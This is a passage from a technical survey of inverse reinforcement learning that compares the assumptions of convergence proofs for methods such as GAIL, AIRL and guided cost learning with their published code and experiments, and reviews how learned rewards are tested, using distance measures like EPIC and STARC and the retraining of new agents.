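| Method | Algorithm in the proof | Code behind the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, 2022 | Exact soft values, one trajectory from each side, plain gradient steps, smooth reward | Ten episodes of soft actor-critic per reward step, five trajectories, Adam, two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Zhang and colleagues | One hidden layer of unlimited width, finitely many actions, soft Q-learning | Two hidden layers of 64 units, continuous actions, soft actor-critic |
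| PIRO | Exact optimal policy, finitely many actions, penalty Cε | Soft actor-critic, continuous actions, adaptive penalty on sampled data |
| GenPQR | Minimum action probability, enough rounds of regression | Estimated probabilities clipped at 0.01, eight rounds in the neural version |

Adam is an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Soft actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy network and a value network with an entropy bonus. When it replaces exact soft values, the main assumption behind the 2022 theorem no longer holds. The reward networks violate another assumption because their hidden units switch on and off abruptly, which makes the gradient jump. With several trained layers, the gradient also has no upper limit.

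The published settings for PIRO on the MuJoCo tasks use one gradient step on the reward per iteration. The description of the algorithm suggests that this step starts from the old reward. If so, the trust-region penalty is zero at the starting point and has a kink there, like |x| at x = 0, so it has no gradient to use in the step. The trust region may therefore contribute little to PIRO's scores.

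GenPQR's experiments are the closest to their theory, but a gap remains. With the experiments' γ of 0.9, eight rounds of regression reduce the bound's term for the starting error only to 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of its initial value.

Details of the code can matter more than the choice of method. Three of these papers ran f-IRL on the same four robots with one demonstration, and its average score as a share of the expert's was:

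| Task | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 86% | 83% | 10% |
| Half-Cheetah | 86% | 91% | 0% |
| Walker | 84% | 84% | 4% |
| Ant | 77% | 82% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report keeping the original settings except for standardised batch sizes and numbers of training steps. When one algorithm's score can vary this much between papers, a lead of a few percent over f-IRL is weak evidence that ML-IRL's convergence proof makes any practical difference.

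## Adversarial methods: proofs about an ideal game, experiments with the real algorithm

GAIL, the method that beat PIRO on Hopper, trains two networks against each other. The learner imitates the expert, and the discriminator tries to tell their behaviour apart. The learner earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce realistic images in the same way. The theorems about adversarial methods describe a game in which both sides play perfectly and have unlimited data, whereas the real algorithms update the two networks in small alternating steps and start from a handful of demonstrations.

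### Guided cost learning

The earliest of the three methods in this section, *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), has no explicit discriminator. It was designed to fit a neural-network reward by maximum entropy on real robots, without a model of their dynamics. The difficulty is computing Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible behaviours. For the taxi driver's three routes, Z is 32 + 32 + 16 = 80, but nobody can list everything a robot arm might do. *Guided Cost Learning* instead estimates Z by drawing behaviours from a known distribution q and averaging exp(reward)/q over the sample.

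This works well only if q resembles the answer. Suppose the sampler takes route A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. About 90% of five-trip samples then contain only A, and the estimate of Z comes out at 32/0.98, or 33. If the sampler instead takes the routes 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, every trip gives exactly 80, since 32/0.4 = 16/0.2 = 80. The best sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and the algorithm trains its policy towards it:

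1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the results to a pool of all samples so far.
2. Estimate Z from the pool and move the reward network's weights along the gradient of the estimated likelihood.
3. Improve the policy under the new reward, with a limit on how much it may change.

The main text contains no convergence theorem. Its argument concerns an ideal version, in which unlimited samples make the estimate of Z exact and full policy optimisation makes the samples follow exp(reward). With small samples, the objective can become unbounded. If the demonstrations include route C but the sample doesn't, a flexible network can raise C's reward without limit, because C doesn't contribute to the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened until they added demonstrations to the sample. They also added two penalties, one for rewards that change unevenly over time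 and one for rewards that fall as a demonstration proceeds.

In their robot experiments, people guided a PR2 robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to put a plate in a rack and the other was to pour almonds into a cup. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also samples but never adapts its sampler:

| Task | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
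|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last two columns test different things. The policy trained alongside the reward poured successfully in most trials, but a new policy trained on the finished reward alone, for a new cup position, succeeded in only a third. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned rewards tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds, but it means the first policy's 84.7% success rate is weak evidence about the reward.

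### GAIL: matching every visit

If the reward is disposable, one might skip it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask what policy comes out when someone first infers a reward by maximum entropy and then trains on it. They work with the discounted visit counts d(s, a) from the linear programming method, and let the reward be any function of state and action. Their main theorem covers finite sets of states and actions and an expert whose policy is known exactly. It shows that the two steps together find the policy that minimises

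(a measure of the mismatch between the learner's d and the expert's) − (entropy).

The designer's penalty on rewards determines how the mismatch between learner and expert is measured. With no penalty, the mismatch must be zero, so the learner visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert. Allowing only linear rewards gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching or Syed and Schapire's game, depending on the limits on the weights.

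Matching d exactly is a stronger guarantee than matching features. A policy's value is the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a), so two policies with the same d have the same value under every reward function of states and actions. A learner that matches d can't swap route A for the road past the school, as a feature-matching learner could, because taking each road is a different action.

However, exact matching is useless with a finite recording, because it would forbid the learner from entering any state that the expert did not visit in that recording. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that makes the mismatch a Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the learner's visits from the expert's, and it is zero only when their visit frequencies are identical. A small divergence limits the loss in performance. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a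 divergence of 0.0001 means a performance gap of at most 2, on a scale from −100 to 100.

A trained discriminator's failure to tell the learner from the expert doesn't prove that the divergence is small. A better classifier might still find a difference, so the result gives only a lower bound. With finite data, an unlimited classifier could memorise the demonstrations and reject even a perfect copy of the expert, because in a continuous environment the learner almost never lands on exactly a recorded state. A working system therefore has to restrict the discriminator, although the theorem assumes that it can be any function.

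### What the discriminator knows at equilibrium

Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention.) The best discriminator is

D = d_expert/(d_expert + d_learner),

and the learner's reward is −ln(1 − D). For the taxi driver, who takes the routes 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, this gives:

| Learner's trips by A, B and C | D for A and B | D for C | Reward for A and B | Reward for C |
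|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The middle row shows the equilibrium, where the learner matches the driver, the discriminator does no better than chance, and every route has the same reward. If a landslide closes A, this reward ranks B and C equally. The reward in the first row ranks B higher, while the reward in the third ranks C higher because the learner has been taking C too rarely. The reward reflects the learner's remaining errors, as the final weights of the projection method did.

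An entropy bonus of weight λ changes this slightly. For a single choice, the equilibrium reward for each option is λ times the logarithm of the learner's probability of choosing it, plus a constant. With λ = 0.001, the reward for B would be about 0.0007 higher than for C. A trained network is unlikely to preserve such a small difference, and even a network that reproduced the equilibrium reward exactly would only encode the learner's policy.

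### A game that spirals

The theorem shows where the equilibrium is but not how to get there. GAIL looks for it by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at separating them from the expert's.
3. Use −ln(1 − D) as the reward and improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

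Such steps can fail to reach an equilibrium even in the simplest possible game. Let one player choose x to make the product xy small, and let the other choose y to make it large. At (0, 0) neither can gain by moving. With simultaneous gradient steps of size η, the update is

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx,

and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² every time. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the point is 1.64 away from the equilibrium after 100 steps and about 145 away after 1,000. Each player is correctly following their own gradient, but their combined steps carry them outwards.

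GAIL's players move alternately. In the xy game, if y's update uses the new x instead of the old one, the point circles forever at a distance of 0.97 to 1.03 from the equilibrium. It converges only if something damps the rotation. With an added penalty of (λ/2)x² on x, where λ is small, simultaneous steps spiral inwards whenever η is smaller than λ. The entropy bonus could provide this damping in GAIL, but Ho and Ermon set it to zero on all but one of their tasks.

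The example shows that a game can have a good equilibrium that the algorithm fails to find. It doesn't prove that GAIL will spiral, because GAIL's two neural networks are far more complicated than x and y.

### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. Each demonstration contained only about 50 states and actions. They compared GAIL with copying the expert's actions and with versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's methods that train the same policy networks. The scores for the smallest datasets on the five walking and running robots were:

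| Task | Demonstrations | Copying | Feature matching | Syed and Schapire's game | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

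GAIL won by large margins, mostly over methods with better guarantees. The exceptions are Walker, where Syed and Schapire's game scored slightly higher, and a simple arm called Reacher, where copying scored −11 with four demonstrations and GAIL scored −67. Linear methods depend on their features, and no one had chosen features that would give a walking robot's expert a high reward.

The scores are averages over 50 test runs. For these five robots, Ho and Ermon don't average over repeated training, so the table can't show how often GAIL fails to learn. GAIL also needs many steps of interaction with the environment. Half-Cheetah took 25 million (500 rounds of 50,000) and Humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon note that training the experts from the true reward took about as many.

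### When GAIL provably converges

If the reward is linear, with a weight vector of bounded length, and the learner's mismatch is measured on the listed features, the game is close to Syed and Schapire's. A similar argument then shows that the average play over T rounds comes within a constant times 1/√T of the equilibrium, provided the reward player takes gradient steps on the weights and the learner uses multiplicative updates with accurate value estimates.

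The guarantee depends on averaging. In the xy game with 10,000 simultaneous steps of size 0.01, the last point is 1.65 away from the equilibrium, but the average of all the points is 0.009 away. So the guarantee applies to a learner that picks one of its past policies at random, whereas people normally keep the last one. Getting within 0.01 also takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, while Ho and Ermon ran 200 to 1,500.

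Liu and colleagues (2021) proved a convergence result for GAIL with linear functions, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) covers neural networks. Proofs usually extend the linear case to networks by assuming a very wide network, under the conditions on width and starting weights described in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues point out that both results show only that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert's in expectation, and that neither addresses recovering the expert's reward. The phrase "global convergence", as in the title of *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020), likewise refers to the imitation game. In this report's terms, these are optimisation and matching guarantees.

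In fact, good convergence can destroy the reward. If the designer penalises the weights by (λ/2)‖w‖² and adds no entropy bonus, the reward player's best choice is

w = (μ_E − μ(π))/λ,

which is the feature mismatch again, divided by λ. The closer the learner comes to matching the taxi driver, the closer the weights come to (0, 0). Without the penalty, every weight vector is equally good once the features match, so the final reward depends on where the algorithm happened to stop.

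### AIRL: putting the policy inside the discriminator

GAIL's discriminator forgets the reward because it has to learn everything that distinguishes the expert from the learner. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) shows that sampling-based maximum entropy learning is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the learner's probabilities as an input. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical algorithm, AIRL. Its discriminator has the form

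D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where the learner's probability π is supplied and only f is trained. At equilibrium D is still ½ everywhere, but now that requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability. For the taxi driver, f is ln 0.4 for A and B and ln 0.2 for C. The difference is ln 2, the same as the difference between their true rewards, so after the landslide f favours B.

For an expert who makes a sequence of choices, this f is the logarithm of the policy. As the two-door house showed, such a reward may contain nothing more than a copied policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

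f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the learner's, using samples from the last 20 rounds.
3. Give the learner the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π, and improve the policy.

After training, the designer keeps g and discards h. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes AIRL and guided cost learning as approximations to maximum entropy IRL that need no model of the dynamics. During training, the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum entropy gradient only once the policy is soft-optimal for the current f, and one policy step per round doesn't guarantee that.

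### Why a state-only reward can move house

In the two-door house, the soft-optimal expert takes door a, which leads to room X, with odds of e^0.9 to 1. So f must be 0.9 higher for door a than for door b. The reward g for being in the hall is the same whichever door he takes, which means the shaping term has to account for the difference:

0.9h(X) − 0.9h(Y) = 0.9, so h(X) − h(Y) = 1.

Each room has only one way out. The expert takes it with probability 1, so f must be ln 1 = 0 there, which gives

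g(X) + 0.9h(hall) − h(X) = 0 and g(Y) + 0.9h(hall) − h(Y) = 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives g(X) − g(Y) = h(X) − h(Y) = 1, the true difference. If someone swaps the rooms, a learner trained on g changes doors as the expert would.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and that h equals the expert's value function up to a constant, under these conditions:

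- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- Every action has one certain outcome.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.
- AIRL has found the optimal f.

This is a recovery guarantee, and for state-only rewards it implies transfer. But the last condition assumes that the optimisation succeeds, which the paper never proves. The house fails the linking condition because X and Y are linked to each other but not to the hall. As a result, g does not determine how the rooms compare with the hall. Letting the expert wait in the hall would add the missing link.

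A related theorem in the paper allows random outcomes. The linking condition isn't enough in that case, so the theorem requires the actions to have sufficiently different effects. Suppose both doors lead at random to X, to Y or back to the hall, each a third of the time. All the states are linked, but the expert has no reason to prefer either door, whatever the rooms are worth. A reward that ranks X and Y the wrong way round therefore fits his behaviour perfectly but fails in the original house.

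According to another theorem, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is right for rewards that depend on the state and action, since a preference between two actions would still affect behavior in an environment where both lead to the same state. But the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and for those it conflicts with Ng, Harada and Russell's result on potential shaping. Restricting rewards to the state is therefore useful, but other kinds of reward can also transfer.

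### Mazes and missing legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state had a reward of 1. With g restricted to states, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the learner performed optimally after the dynamics changed. When g could also depend on actions, AIRL found a shaped reward, and the learner did only slightly better than random after the change. This is direct evidence about recovery, since the true reward was known. The recovery theorem doesn't cover these environments, because their outcomes were random.

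The larger transfer tests moved a wall in a maze, so that the old route to the goal was blocked, and shrank and disabled two of a four-legged robot's legs. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal in the altered maze consistently. On the disabled robot, the average scores over five runs were:

| What the researchers transferred | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward from AIRL, states only | 130.3 |
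| Reward from a discriminator over whole trajectories, states only | −43.4 |
| Policy from GAIL | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

AIRL's robot learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no demonstration contained, so the reward evidently captured something of the goal. But the robot reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. In these continuous tasks, g was a linear function and only the shaping term used a neural network. That simplification probably helps when the task is to move forwards, and the result doesn't show that a neural-network reward would transfer as well.

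Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores in the original environment. With 50 demonstrations and five runs, state-only AIRL scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,840 for unrestricted AIRL and 1,643 for GAIL. On Ant, the state-only version scored 1,089 and the unrestricted version 1,239. Someone who chose between the two versions by imitation score would therefore pick unrestricted AIRL, which the theorem doesn't cover.

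Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward can lose information that earlier policies learned from, because the discriminator only has to correct the learner's current mistakes. The final reward is then hard to use for training a policy from scratch. Keeping samples from the last 20 rounds reduces the problem, but the theorem about the equilibrium doesn't address it, since a reward can rank good behaviours correctly and still be a poor guide for an untrained policy.

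AIRL scored lower than f-IRL and ML-IRL in Zeng and colleagues' later transfer test, but their table gives AIRL a score of exactly 130.3, so they probably copied the figure from the original AIRL paper instead of running AIRL themselves.

### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices at once. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, mostly picking the settings at random. They then compared the scores each choice could reach when the other settings were reasonably well tuned. This guards against a common fault in such comparisons, where a new method wins because its settings happen to suit it.

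GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, so the learner collects more reward the longer it survives. Even with a discriminator that has learned nothing, the reward is 0.69 per step, so a robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps would collect 693, and one that falls after 100 steps would collect 69. On tasks that end when the robot falls or drops something, Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the alternatives. The advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, which lets rewards continue after an episode ends. They conclude that much of the learning on those tasks comes from the sign of the reward, not from imitation. Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid are all tasks of this kind. Half-Cheetah isn't, which makes GAIL's score there the most convincing in Ho and Ermon's table.

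Stability depended on details that the theorems don't cover. Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. AIRL-style and GAIL-style learners did very well on the four easiest robot tasks without regularizing the discriminator. Regularization helped on harder tasks, where ordinary dropout and weight decay worked nearly as well as techniques designed for adversarial training.

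Without restraints inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the learner's. This agrees with the convergence proofs for the algorithms of Renard and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues, which require the reward to change slowly relative to the policy. Chen and colleagues' 2025 trust region method takes a similar approach to stability but has no discriminator.

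The results for AIRL's own components show that a change can improve imitation while undermining reward learning. The shaping term made little difference to the imitation scores. Supplying the learner's probability to the discriminator made them significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, which learns from old samples. But that input keeps the equilibrium reward from becoming constant, so a designer who removed it to improve the scores would lose the basis of the recovery theorem. Orsini and colleagues didn't measure whether rewards transfer, which they note was Fu and colleagues' reason for introducing both components.

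The study's most worrying result is that the best reward formula changed with the source of the demonstrations. On two tasks with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, AIRL's formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and GAIL's did best with demonstrations from people. With human data it also helped to use a smaller discriminator and to hide the expert's actions from it. People pause to think, and they stopped when they considered the task done, whereas every learner's episode lasted exactly 200 steps. No learner could therefore match exactly how often people visited each state, so training could not reach the equilibrium in Ho and Ermon's theorem. Two tasks are too few to settle which formula suits human data, but the result casts doubt on rankings based only on artificial experts.

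## How experiments test a learned reward, and what they miss

Orsini and colleagues weren't unusual in leaving the learned rewards untested. Most experiments on inverse reinforcement learning score a policy, and a policy's score is only indirect evidence about the reward. Researchers use five main measures:

| Measure | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the policy trained alongside the reward | Poor imitation | A reward that can't train a new agent |
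| Inverse learning error | Bad decisions by the best policy under the learned reward | Wrong preferences among options that policy never takes |
| Distance between the learned and true rewards | Wrong preferences, without training a policy | Errors in situations missing from the comparison data |
| Return of a new agent trained from scratch | A reward that works only near the behaviour it was fitted to | Wrong preferences that have no effect in this environment |
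| Return in a changed environment | Copied policies and harmful shaping | Failures under changes nobody tried |

Researchers normally calculate all five measures with the true reward, which they know because they built the test around it. Someone using the method in practice doesn't have the true reward, which is why they need to learn one. They can check for a visible success instead, such as almonds landing in a cup, but that again tests a policy rather than the learned reward.

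### What a policy's score can hide

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "rollout method" for training a policy on the learned reward and observing its behaviour. A correct reward can fail this test if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, and a wrong reward can pass if it happens to favour the right behaviour in the test environment, as weights of (1, 0) do for the driver who always takes route A.

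Early comparisons between methods had the same limitation. Syed and Schapire's driving test counted speed, collisions and off-road events, which describe the policy. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared maximum likelihood with several other methods and report that it always did best on the problems they studied. A version that needs less computation, because it ignores how the optimal policy shifts when the reward changes slightly, did almost as well. They also remark that most recent algorithms at the time aimed more to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour than to recover the actual reward. Rankings from that period are therefore probably better evidence of how well methods imitate behaviour than of how well they learn rewards.

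### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to measure how differently they make an agent act. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values a lot without changing any decision. A tiny reward and its negative lead to opposite decisions, even though their values are almost the same.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, removes the harmless differences first. It replaces each reward R with

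C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. Any potential shaping cancels out in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite ones.

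In the two-door house, a bonus of 0.9 for entering room X and a bonus of 0.9 for choosing door a both produce the expert's behaviour. If every combination of state, action and next state counts equally, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 for the room bonus and about 0.8 for the door bonus. The distance is correctly lower for the room bonus, the only one of the two that would still produce the right behaviour if the rooms were swapped. The comparison includes transitions that can't happen in the original house, such as choosing door a and arriving in Y.

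Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret, which is the return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, is at most

16K‖R‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K limits how much more often any transition occurs under the optimal policies than under the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics for which K is finite. In the house, K is 18 and the bound is about 1,660 times the distance. The worst policy loses only 4.7, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.003.

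*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards that depend on the environment. One version replaces each action's reward with its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than acting at random in that state. It does this for both rewards, rescales the results to a standard length and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For the true reward and the bonus on door a, it is 0 in the original house and 2, the maximum, in the swapped one. The designer therefore has to compute the distance in the environment where the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because one can sample from that environment. That is reasonable for a planned change, but nobody can sample in advance from an environment altered by a landslide.

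STARC distances have stronger guarantees than EPIC. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to the first policy loses at most a constant times the STARC distance. This loss is measured under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. At least one such switch also loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small exactly when the distance is small. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound grows with the size of the reward, which shaping can increase without changing the gap between the best and worst returns.

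Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. They also tried a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where the distance has to be estimated from samples:

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
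| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which always increases the estimate. A designer who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell whether the learned reward was perfect or seriously wrong.

Researchers who don't know the true reward can still compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest taking rewards that different methods learned from different data, grouping similar ones, and trusting the larger groups more. Agreement is some evidence that a reward is correct, but methods that share a false assumption, such as the wrong discount factor, can agree on a wrong reward.

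### Accurate on the data, wrong after optimisation

A designer might instead check the learned reward on recorded trips that the algorithm didn't use for training. Skalse and colleagues object that this check covers only the kinds of trips in the recording, and that an agent optimising the reward will make different kinds.

Suppose the taxi driver has a fourth route, D, with a true reward of −2.5. By the exponential rule, he takes it about once in 1,000 trips. The learned reward is correct for A, B and C but gives D a value of 4, an error of 6.5. Averaged over the driver's trips, the error is about 0.0065, which looks excellent. But an agent that maximises this reward takes D every time and earns 6 less per trip than it would on A or B. Even a soft-optimal agent with temperature 1 takes D on about 41% of trips.

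The loss is at most the average error divided by the rarest route's share of the test data. Here, that bound is 6.5. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 when one route makes up a thousandth of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. If a route never appears in the data, no average error is small enough to guarantee this. The factor K in the EPIC bound plays the same role as dividing by the rarest route's share.

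Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar failure in a small grid world. They trained a network directly on the true reward, using transitions from an expert, and its output closely matched that reward on similar transitions. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the network used only the image after each move, which isn't enough to compute the true reward. In a variant containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object. The network failed even though training on the true reward provides far more information than demonstrations do.

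Inspecting a reward in this way can raise suspicions even when nobody knows the true one. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes inspection easier by learning the reward as a computer program. A language model proposes and revises candidate programs in an evolutionary search, guided by the expert's trajectories. Sapora and colleagues report accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, grid worlds with written instructions (BabyAI) and tasks on an Android phone (AndroidWorld). In the two-door house, anyone reading such a program would notice a line that rewards choosing door a regardless of where it leads, though the demonstrations alone would give no reason to reject it.

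### A new agent, trained from scratch

A more direct test freezes the learned reward and trains a new agent on it. Gleave and colleagues did this in the maze from the AIRL paper, both with the wall in its original position and after moving it. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and values closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC distance, expert's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | Policy trained alongside | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
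|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on its rewards did far worse, even in the original maze. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that state-only AIRL succeeded in their altered maze. The comparison between AIRL's rewards and those learned from labels and preferences is uneven, because labels and preferences carry more information than demonstrations and were generated by a program that knew the true reward. Still, the failure in the original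 maze doesn't depend on that comparison.

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward by hand to defeat their own distance measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance between the two rewards is practically zero on the expert's data. Adding random exploration to the data reveals the difference. They note that a black-box test of a reward gives information only about the transitions it visits.

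McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes retraining fail. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations. A program supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of short stretches of behaviour and choosing between them with an exponential rule based on the true reward. An agent trained on the reward as it was being learned generated new stretches to compare. The researchers argue that if the finished reward can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy and used the reward only as an intermediate step.

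The main experiment used the Half-Cheetah robot and 2,000 comparisons per reward. It varied how long the first agent trained while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents were trained on each reward. Longer training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. A designer who chose the setting by the first agent's score would therefore get the rewards that were worst for retraining.

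McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained agent supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the learned reward contains little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent needs that information because it starts out behaving badly. The recorded comparisons fit this explanation, since those from the longest training mostly show high-reward behaviour, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

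The other main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had assigned spuriously high rewards to parts of the outer room that rarely appeared in the data. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. The first agent's performance barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed the improvement in the reward.

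Tests can also disagree. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward increased after 400,000 training steps, but agents retrained on the learned reward did no worse. The added error might hurt agents in other settings, or it might never matter.

These environments are simple and their preferences are artificial, so they don't show how often retraining fails in inverse reinforcement learning. AIRL's maze results and guided cost learning's trouble with the pouring task suggest that it sometimes does. But McKinney and colleagues mention that agents retrained on f-IRL's rewards matched the expert in f-IRL's own tests.

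*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the retraining test to a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward. New agents trained on the repaired reward did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper sensibly recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair. But this means the reward is known to work only up to a certain amount of optimisation, and a more efficient training algorithm might exceed that amount in fewer steps.

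### Choosing settings without the true reward

Even a fair final test can overstate how well an algorithm works if researchers used the true reward to tune it. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* by training more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks. They used behavioural cloning (copying the expert's actions), an adversarial method like GAIL, and a method that minimises a distance between the learner's and the expert's behaviour.

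For each method and task they tried 100 combinations of settings, with five random seeds. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom could see 25 of the combinations and had to pick one without the true reward. The practitioners could go by one of four measures:

- how closely the agent's actions matched the expert's in the recorded states
- how closely the states the agent visited matched the expert's
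- how unfamiliar the agent's states looked to a network trained on the expert's
- how much of the learned reward the agent collected

Matching the visited states worked best for all three methods. Practitioners who used it to choose both the method and its settings got returns similar to the demonstrator's. But on the four tasks with a simulated hand, each method did much worse than when the true reward guided the choice. Published scores for such tasks may therefore overstate what a user could achieve.

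An agent's total learned reward was a poor guide to its performance, and usually a worse one than how closely its actions matched the expert's. For adversarial methods, Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the reward changing throughout training, which makes scores from different runs impossible to compare. GAIL's rewards for the taxi routes also changed throughout training.

Tuning on a different task with a known reward worked less well than tuning on the task itself by matching the demonstrator's states. An adversarial method tuned on Hopper scored 1.19 on Hopper, 0.12 on Ant and 0.06 on Humanoid, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator.

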